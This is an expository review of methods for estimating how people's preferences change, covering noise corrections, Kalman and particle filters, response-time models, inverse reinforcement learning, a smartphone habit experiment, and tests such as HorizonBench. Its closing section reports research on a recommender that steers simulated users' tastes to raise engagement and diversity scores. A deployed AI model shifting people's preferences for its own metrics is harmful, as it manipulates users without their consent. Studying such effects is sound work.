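This gives a positive speed even if nobody changes. Suppose the item is at 1, people's true preferences have a variance of 1, and each rating contains noise with a variance of 0.25. Someone whose first rating is too low by chance seems to start far from the item, and their second rating will probably be higher. Someone whose first rating is too high seems to start close to the item and then move away. The change therefore correlates with the distance, and the slope is

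apparent speed = noise variance / total variance = 0.25 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.2

A larger sample makes the wrong estimate more precise but doesn't correct it. Replacing the item with a baseline in the same regression gives an apparent speed of 0.2 for hedonic adaptation, so an analyst could find support for both mechanisms in data from people who never changed.

The analyst can fix this by asking for two ratings before the exposure, using the first to measure the distance and the second to measure the change. Noise in one rating then no longer affects both sides of the regression. Noise in the first rating still makes the measured distance less accurate, which makes the slope too small. The covariance between the two early ratings shows how much of their variance is real, here 80%, so dividing the slope by 0.8 gives the true speed.

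| Method | Estimate if nobody changes | Estimate if the true speed is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Same rating for distance and change | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Separate ratings | 0 | 0.08 |
| Separate ratings, corrected for noise | 0 | 0.10 |

The correction assumes that the errors in the two early ratings are independent, so it fails if people simply repeat their first answer.

Noise also distorts estimates of satiation, but in a different direction. In the earlier example of a song played four times, enjoyment fell from 8 to 6, 5 and 4.5. Each value is half the previous one plus 2, so regressing each rating on the one before gives a slope of 0.5, which is the retention. This regression works in Liu and colleagues' model because all the randomness enters through satiation, and a rating reveals the current satiation exactly. If ratings also contain noise, the slope is too small, and the analyst will think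 listeners recover faster than they do.

### Tracking a hidden state

A more general solution is to include the noise in the model. A state-space model consists of an update rule for the hidden state and an observation rule that connects the state to the data. For mere exposure with a single feature, they are

next state = state + g × (item − state) + random change

rating = state × item + rating noise

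If the random terms are normally distributed, the Kalman filter gives the best estimate of the state after each rating. It alternates between predicting the next state and correcting the prediction.

Suppose the filter currently estimates a person's state at 0.2 with a variance of 0.037, and the service shows an item at 1. With g = 0.1, the predicted state is 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.28. If the random change has a variance of 0.01, the variance of the prediction is 0.9² × 0.037 + 0.01 = 0.04. The person then rates the item 0.5, and the noise in ratings has a variance of 0.25.

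weight of the new rating = 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.25) = 0.138

new mean = 0.28 + 0.138 × (0.5 − 0.28) = 0.31

new variance = (1 − 0.138) × 0.04 = 0.034

The estimate moves only slightly towards the rating because the rating is much noisier than the prediction. If the person sees an item without rating it, the filter makes the prediction and skips the correction.

The same calculation gives the likelihood needed to estimate g. The model's predicted distribution for the rating was normal with mean 0.28 and variance 0.29, which has a density of 0.68 at the observed value of 0.5. With the faster speed, g = 0.3, the density would have been 0.75, so this rating favours that speed by a factor of only 1.1. To fit the model, a computer multiplies these densities over all ratings and searches for the parameter values that give the largest product. The same search can estimate the two kinds of randomness,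 which can be distinguished because noise in a rating affects only that rating, whereas a random change in the state carries over to later ones.

Hedonic adaptation and satiation also fit this form. The ordinary Kalman filter works for operant conditioning too, provided people rate everything they experience. The surprise enters through an arctangent and multiplies the hidden state, but it depends only on ratings. Once the person has rated the item, the surprise is a known number and the rule is linear in the hidden state. If people don't rate everything, the surprise is hidden too, and the modeller needs another method.

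Binary choices also require another method, because a choice does not equal the state plus normal noise. A particle filter replaces the normal distribution with many guesses at the state, thousands in real applications. For each new choice, it moves every guess by the update rule and weights it by how probable the person's choice would be if that guess were correct. It then draws a new set of guesses in proportion to the weights. With only three equally likely guesses for the utility gap between A and B, −1, 0 and 1, the probabilities of choosing A are 0.27, 0.5 and 0.73. After the person chooses A, the guesses have weights of 18%, 33% and 49%, and the average rises from 0 to 0.31. Approximating the distribution with a normal one after every choice is faster, but works less well when someone nearly always chooses the same option.

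Most people provide too little data for a reliable estimate of their speed. Hierarchical models help by treating individual speeds as draws from a common distribution, which the modeller estimates from everyone's data. Suppose speeds in the population have a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and one person's data alone give an estimate of 0.3 with a standard error of 0.1. The variances are 0.0025 and 0.01, so the person's data get a weight of 0.0025 / 0.0125 = 20%, and the combined estimate is 0.14. If the standard error were 0.02, the weight would be 86% and the combined estimate 0.27.

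Pulling each person's estimated speed of preference change towards the group average reduces the average error, but it can hide distinct types of people. If half the population never changes and the other half changes quickly, a model that assumes a single bell-shaped distribution of speeds pulls the estimates towards a middle speed that nobody has. A modeller can check for this by fitting a version with two groups.

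### Strength of preference and response times

Even a perfect filter can't distinguish strong preferences from careful choices, so in a dynamic model a change in one can look like a change in the other. If the probability of choosing A rises from 0.7 to 0.85, the product of the utility gap and the sharpness of choice roughly doubles. The person may have come to like A more, or they may like it as much as before but choose more carefully. Most dynamic models exclude the second explanation by assuming the sharpness stays constant.

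Response times can help. In the drift-diffusion model, which psychologists use to explain quick decisions, a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a boundary for one of the options. The drift is the average speed at which evidence builds up, and it represents the utility gap. The height of the boundary represents caution. The probability of choosing A is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2 × boundary × drift))

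This is the logistic rule again, and it too depends only on a product, here the boundary times the drift, so choices alone can't separate the two. Response times can help, because a more cautious person has a higher boundary and takes longer to reach it. Suppose two people both choose A 80% of the time. One has a boundary of 1 and a drift of 0.69, the other a boundary of 2 and a drift of 0.35. The first takes 0.87 seconds on average and the second 3.46, so we can tell from their response times that the first has the stronger preference.

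Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025), in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, base their method on the average decision (each coded as +1 or −1) divided by the average response time. They applied it to an existing experiment in which people chose between smaller payments soon and larger ones later. For each person, they fitted a model to 100 choices and predicted another 40, with an average error of 6%. Including response times improved the predictions and gave larger estimated discount factors, meaning that people seemed more patient. They also report that 95% of response times were within one standard deviation of the prediction. A well-calibrated model would normally have fewer in this range, so the predicted spread was probably too wide.

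The method can also help with data from anonymous groups. Suppose 30% of people strongly prefer A, with a drift of 2, and 70% mildly prefer B, with a drift of −0.5. With a boundary of 1, people choose A only 48% of the time, although the average drift favours A at +0.25. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* proves that response times can be used to recover this average even if each person makes only one choice. The paper's method first estimates the boundary from the distribution of response times, relying mostly on the fastest, and then weights each choice by a function of its response time.

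The proof assumes that everyone has the same boundary. For a model of changing preferences, the boundary would also have to stay the same over time, or the modeller would have to estimate its changes. People who get used to a website may answer faster because they know where to click, and the modeller could mistake this for stronger preferences. Accidental clicks are a particular problem because they are often very fast. Response times also don't remove every ambiguity about noise. Doubling the drift, the boundary and the momentary noise in the evidence leaves both choices and response times unchanged, so researchers assume a fixed amount of momentary noise.

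### Inferring rewards from sequences of choices

So far, each choice has depended only on what the person likes now. But someone who thinks ahead may skip an enjoyable video because they don't want to get hooked. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) reviews two research traditions that try to infer preferences from such forward-looking choices. Economists developed dynamic discrete choice mainly to predict the effects of new policies. One study estimated Danes' preferences for cars under very high taxes, then simulated other tax rates. Computer scientists developed inverse reinforcement learning mainly to train machines from human examples. In the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, Google Maps learned route preferences from 110 million trips.

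Both traditions describe a person who moves between situations and values each action by

value = reward now + discount factor × expected value of what follows

The person then chooses by the many-option logistic rule, applied to these values instead of immediate rewards. Economists attribute the randomness to influences that the analyst cannot see. In inverse reinforcement learning, the decision-maker instead gets a bonus for behaving unpredictably. Rawat and Rust show that the two explanations lead to the same choice probabilities.

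The direct way to fit such a model is to try a set of parameters, solve the person's whole planning problem, compare the predicted choices with the actual ones, and repeat. Another method takes less computation. It first estimates from the data how often people choose each action in each situation, then uses these frequencies to calculate what follows each action. This avoids solving the planning problem again for every set of parameters, but errors in the frequencies carry over into the parameter estimates.

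When preferences change, the situation includes the preference state or habit stock, so the amount of computation grows quickly. If a preference state has eight entries with ten possible levels each, there are 100 million possible states. The number of operations in one step of a standard exact method is proportional to the cube of the number of states, or about 10²⁴. Researchers therefore approximate the values, often with neural networks. The usual methods also assume that the analyst observes everything in the situation except influences that are independent from one moment to the next. This is true of a habit stock calculated from recorded consumption, but not of a preference state with its own random changes.

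### What foresight does to the estimates

In this example, a person decides every day whether to open an app. Opening it creates a habit for the next day, and skipping a day ends the habit. The discount factor is 0.9. The table shows two sets of rewards.

| | Open, no habit | Don't open, no habit | Open, habit | Don't open, habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The habit makes the app more enjoyable | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
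| The habit makes going without unpleasant | 1.9 | 0 | 1.9 | −1 |

With the first set, a person without the habit who ignored the future would open the app 73% of the time. Someone who plans ahead opens it 86% of the time, because doing so makes the app more enjoyable tomorrow. An analyst who overlooks this planning would estimate the immediate reward at 1.82 instead of 1, the same kind of error as in Auer's sugar example.

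The second set of rewards leads to exactly the same choices in every situation. It makes the app more enjoyable to begin with, but the risk of missing the app later offsets this. Rawat and Rust explain that choices reveal only differences between the values of actions, so many sets of rewards fit the same behaviour. These sets can still predict different choices in a new situation. If a treatment prevented the habit from forming, a person with the first set of rewards would open the app 73% of the time, and a person with the second set 87%.

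Economists often resolve the ambiguity by assuming the reward of one action in every situation, for example that doing nothing is always worth zero. Here, that assumption would select the first set of rewards and so rule out withdrawal by assumption rather than evidence. A better solution is to observe people in two environments where actions have sufficiently different consequences. Rawat and Rust report that this is enough to determine rewards up to a constant. Analysts also commonly assume a discount factor and assume that people know how their actions affect the future.

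If rewards may change over time, the same ambiguity arises at every step. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) shows that infinitely many sequences of rewards can explain the same behaviour, and proposes two assumptions to narrow them down. One is that rewards change rarely. The paper's algorithm starts at the end of the record and extends a period of constant rewards backwards as far as the behaviour allows, then starts a new period. This provably gives the fewest possible changes. The other assumption is that rewards are a combination of a few features whose weights vary over time.

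The first assumption suits a sudden change, such as becoming a parent, but not mere exposure, which changes preferences a little with every item. The second is close to the models of Curmei and colleagues, with the preference state as the weights and the item vectors as the features. A psychological update rule narrows the possibilities further by limiting how the weights can change. Shehab and colleagues tested their methods on simulated agents in grid worlds. The methods require the probability of each action at each time, either known or estimated, which is difficult to get for a person because they live through each moment only once.

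### A worked case: smartphone use

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) estimated how far habits and self-control problems explain the use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Their experiment included random assignment and a rest period, and their model allowed for the possibility that people look ahead. About 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded which program was open on their phone. At the start, they spent an average of 153 minutes a day on these apps.

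Allcott and colleagues ran the experiment from March to July 2020, in three-week periods, and assigned two treatments independently. A random quarter of participants got a bonus of $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use during the third period. They learned about the bonus at the start of the second period, so they had time to prepare. A random 60% of participants could set daily time limits for their apps, which took effect the next day. Someone without self-control problems would have no reason to set such limits, but in the final weeks 78% of this group were still using limits tight enough to have reduced their original use.

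In the model, past use builds up a habit stock by the same equation as satiation in the model of Liu and colleagues, but without the noise. Unlike satiation, a larger habit stock makes people want to use the apps more. The model represents self-control problems as temptation, an extra value that people give to using the apps now but would not have given it in advance. Allcott and colleagues also allow for people who underestimate their future temptation or ignore the effect of present use on later habits. They estimated the parameters by deriving how a few average effects depend on them and solving the equations, rather than by using a filter.

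| What they measured | Minutes per day | What it determines | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in use during the bonus | 55.9 | Response to price | $2.68 per hour for each hour of daily use |
| Fall in the next three weeks | 19.2 | Strength of habit | 1.15 minutes of use per minute of stock |
| Fall in the three weeks after that | 12.3 | Retention | 0.30 |
| Fall when people could set limits | 24.3 | Temptation | $1.09 per hour |
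| Underestimate of own future use | 6.1 | Temptation that people don't foresee | $0.27 per hour |

The retention shows how this works. If people don't plan ahead, the fall just after the bonus comes only from the smaller stock it left behind:

19.2 = strength × retention × 55.9

The later fall has two sources, the rest of that effect and the lower use in between:

12.3 = strength × retention² × 55.9 + strength × retention × 19.2

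Dividing the second equation by the first gives retention = 12.3/19.2 − 19.2/55.9 = 0.30, and the first equation then gives the strength. Allcott and colleagues write that an extra minute of daily use in one period raises use by 0.34 minutes in the next period and by 0.10 minutes in the one after. The 0.10 figure leaves out the effect of the higher use in the middle period. With that effect included, the increase two periods later is 12.3/55.9 = 0.22 minutes.

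Participants predicted the bonus's lasting effects quite accurately, yet they hardly prepared for it. Use fell by 5.1 minutes a day in the three weeks before the bonus, mostly in the first half of that period. People who were building better habits for the bonus should have made the largest cuts just before it started. In the second half, use fell by only 2 minutes, compared with the 16 minutes that the model predicts for people who take habit formation fully into account. Allcott and colleagues estimate that participants took account of only 10% of habit formation, although the confidence interval extends to 42%. A survey of people's expectations therefore can't replace a test of whether they act on them.

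Allcott and colleagues' best-known result is that self-control problems cause 31% of use. Access to limits reduced use by 24.3 minutes a day, and they assume that it removed temptation completely. In the model, lower use then shrinks the habit stock, which reduces use further. In the long run, each minute of use maintains a stock that generates another 0.49 minutes, so the total reduction is 24.3 / (1 − 0.49) = 48 minutes, or 31% of the 153 minutes of daily use. This figure is sensitive to the retention, whose confidence interval runs from 0.11 to 0.49. With the other measured effects unchanged, the ends of that interval would give reductions of about 40 and 75 minutes.

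After a court found Meta and Google liable for deliberately designing addictive platforms, Brookings (2026) published a policy brief concluding from the experiment that habit formation compounds self-control problems over time. The results from the group with time limits test this compounding directly, and the model predicts them poorly. With the estimated parameters, the effect of the limits should have grown from 24 minutes in the first three weeks to 33, 38 and finally 41 minutes, but it shrank slightly, to 19 minutes in the last week. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge the conflict and suggest that people may have lost motivation to use the limits, or that habits respond differently to limits than to prices. Until an experiment distinguishes between these explanations, the 24-minute figure is much better supported than the 48-minute one.

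Measuring use only on the phone is another weakness. About half of the time saved by the limits went to other apps, and participants also reported slightly more use of the six types of app on other devices. The bonus did not lead to such substitution. A habit stock calculated from one phone therefore omits some of the use that maintains the habit, and by different amounts for the two treatments.

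The lasting effect of the bonus need not come from psychological habit either. Allcott and colleagues mention that people may have learned something and then forgotten it, or that their connections with friends may have weakened while they used the apps less. The data also can't show whether a larger stock in itself makes people better or worse off, so Allcott and colleagues do not fully estimate how much people would gain from using their phones less.

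## Validating the model against new human choices

The model of smartphone use in the previous section matches the effects used to estimate it because Allcott and colleagues solved its equations to make it match. It poorly predicted the effect of time limits in later weeks, which they had not used. Any dynamic model with a few free parameters can match some data, so a fair test is whether it can predict choices that were not used to fit it. The conclusions that such a test supports depend on the rival models and on how the new choices came about.

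### Rivals that track change without explaining it

Once experiments have shown that preferences change, a static model is a weak baseline. Stronger baselines track these changes without any theory of what causes them.

One such rival gives recent choices more weight. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, took this idea from research on bandit algorithms and applied it to language models. Developers often train these models by direct preference optimisation, which makes the answers people preferred more probable relative to the ones they rejected. Son and colleagues multiply each comparison's contribution to the training loss by

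weight = discount^age

where age is the number of time steps since the newest comparison and the discount is between 0 and 1. As the discount approaches 1, this becomes the ordinary static method. The theory behind it limits how much preferences can change but does not assume a rule for how they change.

Son and colleagues created drift by changing the source of the preference labels partway through their experiments, for instance from one automatic scoring model to another. Their method clearly beat the static one under drift and did equally well without it. But no individual's preferences changed, so the experiments are not evidence about how fast people's tastes change.

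A lower discount makes the estimate adapt faster but also makes it noisier. Take the person whose probability of picking A drops from 0.8 to 0.2. With a long record and a discount of 0.95, the estimate averages 0.56 ten choices after the switch and 0.25 after fifty. With a discount of 0.8, it averages 0.26 after only ten choices, but then fluctuates with a standard deviation of 0.13 instead of 0.06. A poor discount makes the rival too easy to beat, so it is best to tune the discount on earlier data.

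A random-walk model assumes that the preference state changes by a random amount at each step. In the Kalman filter from the previous section, with the same variances but no mere-exposure effect, the weight of each new rating settles at 0.18 if the item is always at 1. The filter is then equivalent to recency weighting with a discount of 0.82, except that it also calculates how uncertain its estimate is.

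A sudden-switch model assumes that preferences stay constant until they jump. Suppose there is a 1% chance before each choice that the person's probability of picking A drops from 0.8 to 0.2. After four Bs in a row, the probability that a switch has happened is 78%, and the model predicts A with probability 0.33. Recency weighting with a discount of 0.95 would still predict A with probability 0.65.

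These rival models don't account for what the person is about to experience, so they make the same forecast for a listener who will hear a month of jazz as for one who will hear none. A mere-exposure model makes different forecasts for the two listeners.

This difference is hard to use when people choose what they consume. Suppose a listener keeps choosing between two unrelated styles, each with an item vector of length 1. Under mere exposure with speed g, the predicted rating of a style after many choices is its share of those choices, with each choice weighted 1 − g times as much as the one after it. If this model predicts choices better than a static one, this shows only that recent choices help predict the next one.

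### Why feedback matters

Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026) prove in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* that an agent cannot keep up with switching preferences if it never uses feedback on its actions. Their agent remembers what a user likes, can ask a question before acting if it is unsure, and can receive a correction afterwards. Suppose it has learned that a user's favourite drink is Coke, and the favourite then changes to Sprite. The agent is still confident the answer is Coke, so it doesn't ask, and nothing it observes before acting reveals the switch. If the switch comes halfway through 1,000 requests, an agent that ignores corrections gets 500 wrong, while one that updates its memory after the first correction gets one wrong.

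In general, the expected number of mistakes without such feedback grows in proportion to the number of requests. With feedback, it grows at most in proportion to the number of switches.

In the proof, the agent may ask questions only when it is unsure. An agent that asked again every 20 requests would also discover the switch, after fewer than 20 mistakes. Liang and colleagues also assume that a correction reveals the right action. If people pick their favourite only 90% of the time, an agent that rewrites its memory after every surprise will often replace a correct entry with a wrong one. Their limit is also of little use for mere exposure, which changes preferences slightly with every item rather than in a few switches.

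Comparisons of models should state how much feedback each model gets. A tracker estimates current preferences from past choices without modeling what changes them. If every model is updated after each choice, trackers do well because they keep correcting their estimates. If the models must predict a month ahead without new choices, a tracker can only repeat its last estimate, so a model with a correct causal rule for how experience changes preferences has an advantage.

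### Later choices, new people and new sequences

The easiest test is to fit the model to the early part of each person's record and predict their later choices. In the kidney study, prediction errors for some participants grew with the distance from the training session, so it makes sense to report errors for short and long gaps separately.

Predicting choices is harder for people whose data were not used to fit the model. The analyst knows how fast preferences typically change in the population, but has at most a few early choices from each new person. Testing on new people exposes models that have only memorised individuals. However, new users of the same service also see items that suit their existing tastes, so a model can still predict their choices well even if the effect it attributes to exposure is really due to taste.

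In the most demanding test, the experimenter chooses new sequences of items. The earlier population shows why. Half the people in it always pick A with probability 0.9, and the other half with probability 0.1. Suppose an analyst wrongly concludes that each experience changes taste, and fits a model in which people repeat their last option 82% of the time. The table compares this model's average log loss with that of two other models.

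| Test | One fixed probability for everyone | Experience changes taste | Fixed differences between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later choices by the same people | 0.693 | 0.471 | 0.325 |
| New people, second free choice | 0.693 | 0.471 | 0.471 |
| New people, free choice after a randomly assigned option | 0.693 | 0.957 | 0.693 |

The wrong model predicts both later choices and new people's choices much better than the pooled one. For new people, it predicts as well as the correct model, because a person's first free choice reflects their taste. When the first option is assigned at random, it is unrelated to taste, so half of the people pick A whichever option they got. The wrong model still predicts an 82% or 18% chance of picking A, which is less accurate than predicting 50% for everyone.

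The correct model predicts later choices better, but only because people's tastes are fixed and the model has enough data on each person. If tastes drifted for reasons unrelated to experience, the latest choice would help predict the next one even after accounting for lasting differences between people. A psychological mechanism implies that a different experience would have led to different preferences, and the only direct test of this is to assign people different sequences of experiences.

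The comics experiment would allow such a test because Liu and colleagues released the data. A modeller could fit the rules to the people who chose their own series, then predict the difference between the cyclic and blocked orders. Liu and colleagues picked comics partly because few people start with strong feelings about them, so a model that passes might still overestimate how much recommendations change people's taste in music.

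### A test that separates three mechanisms

Even an assigned sequence of items can't distinguish between candidate models that all predict the same result. To separate mere exposure, satiation and discovery, researchers can repeat an unfamiliar item, add a break, and introduce a similar new item. They also need to ask people, before they try an item, how much they expect to enjoy it and, afterwards, how much they did.

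| Mechanism | After repetition | After a rest | Similar new item, straight after repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mere exposure | Enjoyment rises | Enjoyment stays higher | Enjoyment is higher, but by less |
| Satiation | Enjoyment falls | Enjoyment recovers | Enjoyment is lower, if the stock attaches to features |
| Discovery of an underrated item | Expectation rises, enjoyment stays level | Expectation stays higher | Expectation is higher, enjoyment is unaffected |
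| Discovery of an overrated item | Expectation falls, enjoyment stays level | Expectation stays lower | Expectation is lower, enjoyment is unaffected |

For mere exposure, the table assumes that the item starts below the ceiling in Curmei and colleagues' rule. People may get bored with the session, so a control group should spend the same time on unrelated items. Each rating is another exposure, so separate, randomly assigned groups should rate the item right after the repetitions, rate it after the rest period, or rate only the similar item.

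A rest period is especially useful when several mechanisms operate at once. Suppose average enjoyment falls from 5 to 4 after repetition, then rises to 6 after a week's rest. Satiation explains the fall but not why enjoyment ends above 5, so there must also have been some lasting increase, such as an increase from mere exposure. If enjoyment instead rises with repetition and returns to 5 during the rest, a possible explanation is mere exposure combined with hedonic adaptation.

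If researchers can observe only choices, they can randomly give half the participants a flattering description of an item and the other half an unflattering one. Discovery predicts that the two groups' opinions will move towards the item's true value from opposite sides. Mere exposure predicts that both groups will come to like the item more.

The number of repetitions also matters. *Discovery Dynamics* (2022), a paper on repeated exposure to music, describes an account in which familiarity raises liking but overexposure produces tedium. People tested after many repetitions might already be past their peak liking, and the result would look like satiation. Adding groups with two and five repetitions could detect an earlier rise in liking.

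The number of participants needed depends strongly on how the items are presented. At the rates that Curmei and colleagues report for product images, five exposures would add 1 point to a rating if they were inconspicuous but only 0.15 points if they drew attention to the design. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, a study would need about 36 people per group in the first case and nearly 1,600 in the second to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference from a control group.

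### Scoring and the limit set by noise

Suppose a person choosing between A and B picks A with probability 0.9 each time, independently of earlier answers. A model that always predicts A is right 90% of the time. A model that predicts A only a fraction q of the time has a lower expected accuracy, 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q), so no model can exceed 90% expected accuracy. A model with 88% accuracy has achieved 95% of the possible improvement over random guessing, which is right 50% of the time.

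In a small test, a model can exceed the limit by luck. With 100 choices, the model that always predicts A gets at least 95 right about 6% of the time.

Researchers can estimate the limit by asking the same question twice. Someone who picks A with probability 0.9 gives the same answer both times with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Working backwards from the agreement rate gives

highest accuracy = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

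which is again 0.9. If some questions are harder than others, using the average agreement makes the limit slightly too high. It is also too high if people remember and repeat their first answer. The limit applies to models that know the person's preference state, and a model that also knew their mood might predict some of what looks like noise.

Accuracy does not measure whether a model is overconfident. In this example, three models that always favour A have the same accuracy but different log losses.

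| Probability the model gives to A | Expected accuracy | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 90% | 0.551 |
| 0.90 | 90% | 0.325 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.470 |

The lowest possible log loss is 0.325, which is also the best result in the earlier comparison of tests.

When a calibrated model gives a choice a probability of 0.9, people make that choice about 90% of the time. The static model in the first section looked calibrated over a whole record, although it was wrong in both halves. Analysts should therefore check calibration separately for different numbers of exposures and different lengths of rest. To compare two models, they should calculate the difference in log loss for each person and base its standard error on the variation between people, because choices by the same person are not independent.

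### HorizonBench

*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can infer a user's current preferences from months of conversation. The researchers also collected a data set on how people's preferences change, which may be more useful than the benchmark for testing an update rule.

Over 13 weeks, 160 people completed seven surveys, spaced about two weeks apart. In each survey, they rated the same 52 everyday preferences on a seven-point scale. The items cover 13 categories, from food and daily rhythms to risk and work style. Participants also described a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks and rated six preferences it might affect. At the next survey, they reported whether the experience had happened and rated those six preferences again. The data contain 83,024 ratings.

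Participants also forecast their own ratings for each remaining survey. Li and colleagues note that this allows a test of projection bias, people's tendency to overestimate how closely their future tastes will resemble their present ones, but they do not report how accurate the forecasts were. Such forecasts would be another good baseline for a dynamic model, because a service could simply ask people how they expect their tastes to change.

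Li and colleagues counted an experience as changing someone's preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. Of the 470 experiences that took place or were under way and had complete ratings, 17.5% met this criterion. The ratings that moved changed by 3.64 points on average.

Noise might account for many of these changes. If each rating had an independent 13% chance of moving three points by noise alone, about 18% of experiences would meet the criterion. Those experiences would have an average of 2.2 changed ratings, compared with 2.61 in the data. The difference may be because experiences changed related preferences together, or because a minority of participants answered erratically. Cancelled plans would be a useful comparison, but Li and colleagues excluded them from this calculation. The sample is also unusual, since 87% of participants worked in data annotation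 or AI training.

The benchmark's users are simulated. To change a user's preferences, the benchmark's software selects two to five related ones, and a language model invents a life event that would change them all and gives their new values. Another conversation mentions the event without stating the new preferences. In one example, a restaurant owner who liked comforting stories when upset comes to prefer step-by-step plans. The human data determine only how often life events change preferences, set at 15%, and how large the changes should be.

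The benchmark has 4,245 questions about 360 such users, each of whom has about six months of conversation. A model must pick which of five replies suits the user now. If the preference has changed, one of the wrong replies usually suits the old preference. Li and colleagues kept only questions that five language models had all answered wrongly without the full history, so a model can score below the 20% expected from guessing.

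The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% correctly, and ten models scored below 20%. On average, the models got 25.1% right when the preference had changed and 27.9% when it had not. They had trouble with the task in general, and changed preferences made it only slightly harder.

Li and colleagues emphasise that models chose the outdated preference in 29.2% of their wrong answers, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly. But this excess comes mainly from questions generated by OpenAI's o3, where the figure was 38.2%. For the two other generators, which produced three quarters of the questions, the figures were 25.7% and 24.6%.

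They tested two newer models on 200 questions about changed preferences.

| What the model received | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Only the relevant conversations | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| The relevant conversations and a sentence stating the new preference | 49.0% | 69.0% |

Removing irrelevant conversations did not help, but stating the change did, so part of the difficulty is inferring the new preference from the event. Even when the preference was stated outright, GPT-6 Astra was wrong half the time, so its low score must have other causes too.

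The official answers are also open to dispute. In a check of 60 questions, three people saw the old preference and the user's description of the event, and most of them chose the official new preference in 86.7% of cases. HorizonBench therefore tests whether a model draws the inferences that another model built into the story and that people mostly share, but not whether real people change this way after such events.

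### What a wrong model costs

Inferring people's rewards from their behaviour can give misleading results if the model of how they choose is wrong. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality, including shortsightedness and optimism. An observer who treated systematic biases as random mistakes could end up with worse estimates of the rewards than one who ignored the behaviour and kept their initial beliefs. For example, a shortsighted person may walk to a small reward nearby because they haven't considered a larger one further away. The observer then wrongly concludes that the person doesn't value the distant reward much more.

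In many of Chan and colleagues' simulations, an observer who assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength did much better than one who assumed random mistakes. This suggests that, when modeling preference change, choosing the right mechanism may matter more than estimating its speed precisely. But the simulated people had fixed preferences, so this idea needs to be tested on preferences that change.

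Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, derive both a worst case and a reassuring limit for the error in inferred rewards. In the worst case, the squared error is more than half the largest possible, even though the assumed model is almost exactly right in every situation. Their proof constructs a person who behaves as the model predicts except for a tendency to take exactly the actions in the data. Real people are unlikely to have a bias that matches the analyst's sample so closely.

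The reassuring limit requires the logarithm of the choice probabilities to curve downwards at least as strongly as a parabola when the reward parameters change. If c measures that curvature, then

expected squared error in the rewards ≤ (2 / c) × average divergence

The divergence measures how far the model's probabilities are from the person's true ones, averaged over the situations the person encounters. Suppose a person picks A with probability 0.8 because the utility gap is 1.39. The analyst's model understates how strongly the utility gap affects choices, and gives 0.75 for the same gap. The divergence is only 0.007, but the analyst must estimate the gap at 1.75 to explain the choices. If the gap cannot exceed 1.75, c is about 0.10 and the formula limits the error to 0.37, close to the actual error of 0.36.

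Hong and colleagues also tested their conclusion with data from 10 people who played a spacecraft-landing game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash too early. As the researchers moved the assumed model from near-perfect play towards a model of these players, their estimate of where the players wanted to land steadily improved. This is encouraging, but the researchers had to estimate only one unknown number, and the model improved in exactly the right direction.

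The curvature condition can fail for people who foresee changes in their preferences. Someone who likes an app a little may open it more often than someone who is indifferent, while someone who likes it a lot may avoid it for fear of forming a habit. The limit also applies only to situations like those in the data. In the earlier example of a repeated item, the model that combined mere exposure with adaptation and the model with adaptation alone made identical predictions until the repetitions stopped, and very different ones afterward. A model can therefore have no measurable error on the data and still be badly wrong about a new sequence.

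### What researchers have tested so far

Curmei and colleagues published their three rules in 2022, and no study since then seems to have fitted all three to human data, although a little-known one may exist. The mere-exposure model from Deezer comes closest, but it covers only one of the three effects. Even an excellent fit to ordinary listening records would not show whether the songs changed people's tastes or people chose songs they already liked.

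Parts of the missing test could be run on other data. The comics data can be used to test predictions about repetition and variety, but not about recovery, because the sessions included no long rest. The surveys by Li and colleagues cover three months and include people's expectations, but participants planned their own experiences, and nobody recorded everything they encountered in between.

Curmei and colleagues suggest small user studies for researchers without access to a real recommender. Such a study could use invented products or unfamiliar music, assign the sequences at random and include a break of a week or more. A test of operant conditioning would also need to vary whether items turn out better or worse than people expect. The researchers could fit the rules to some of the sequences, then publish predictions for the others before collecting ratings for them.

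## Using a fitted model when the system can change the person

A model that passed such a test would predict how a person's tastes respond to any sequence of items. A recommender could also use the model to search for a sequence that produces a chosen set of tastes. Shifting people's tastes can raise a recommender's scores on the measures that services use to judge it.

### A recommender that gains by moving tastes

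Curmei and colleagues demonstrate this with a small change to softmax selection. After each rating, their recommender computes the direction in which its estimate of the user's preferences last moved. It then discards every item that points the other way and applies softmax to the rest. When simulated users' preferences changed through mere exposure, they circled through the space of items faster than under ordinary softmax, and the recommender did better on engagement and diversity. When preferences were fixed, it did worse than ordinary softmax.

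Engagement here is the average rating. Diversity is the entropy of the recommendations, −Σ p ln p, where p is each item's share of them. Entropy is highest when every item appears equally often.

Curmei and colleagues prove that, when ratings are fixed, softmax gives the highest entropy for any required average rating. When a recommender shifts a little probability from one item to another, entropy changes in proportion to the difference between the items' log probabilities, and the average rating changes in proportion to the difference between their ratings. At the best trade-off, the ratio of these two differences is the same for every pair of items, because otherwise further shifts could raise entropy at the same average rating. An item's log probability therefore rises linearly with its rating, which is the softmax rule.

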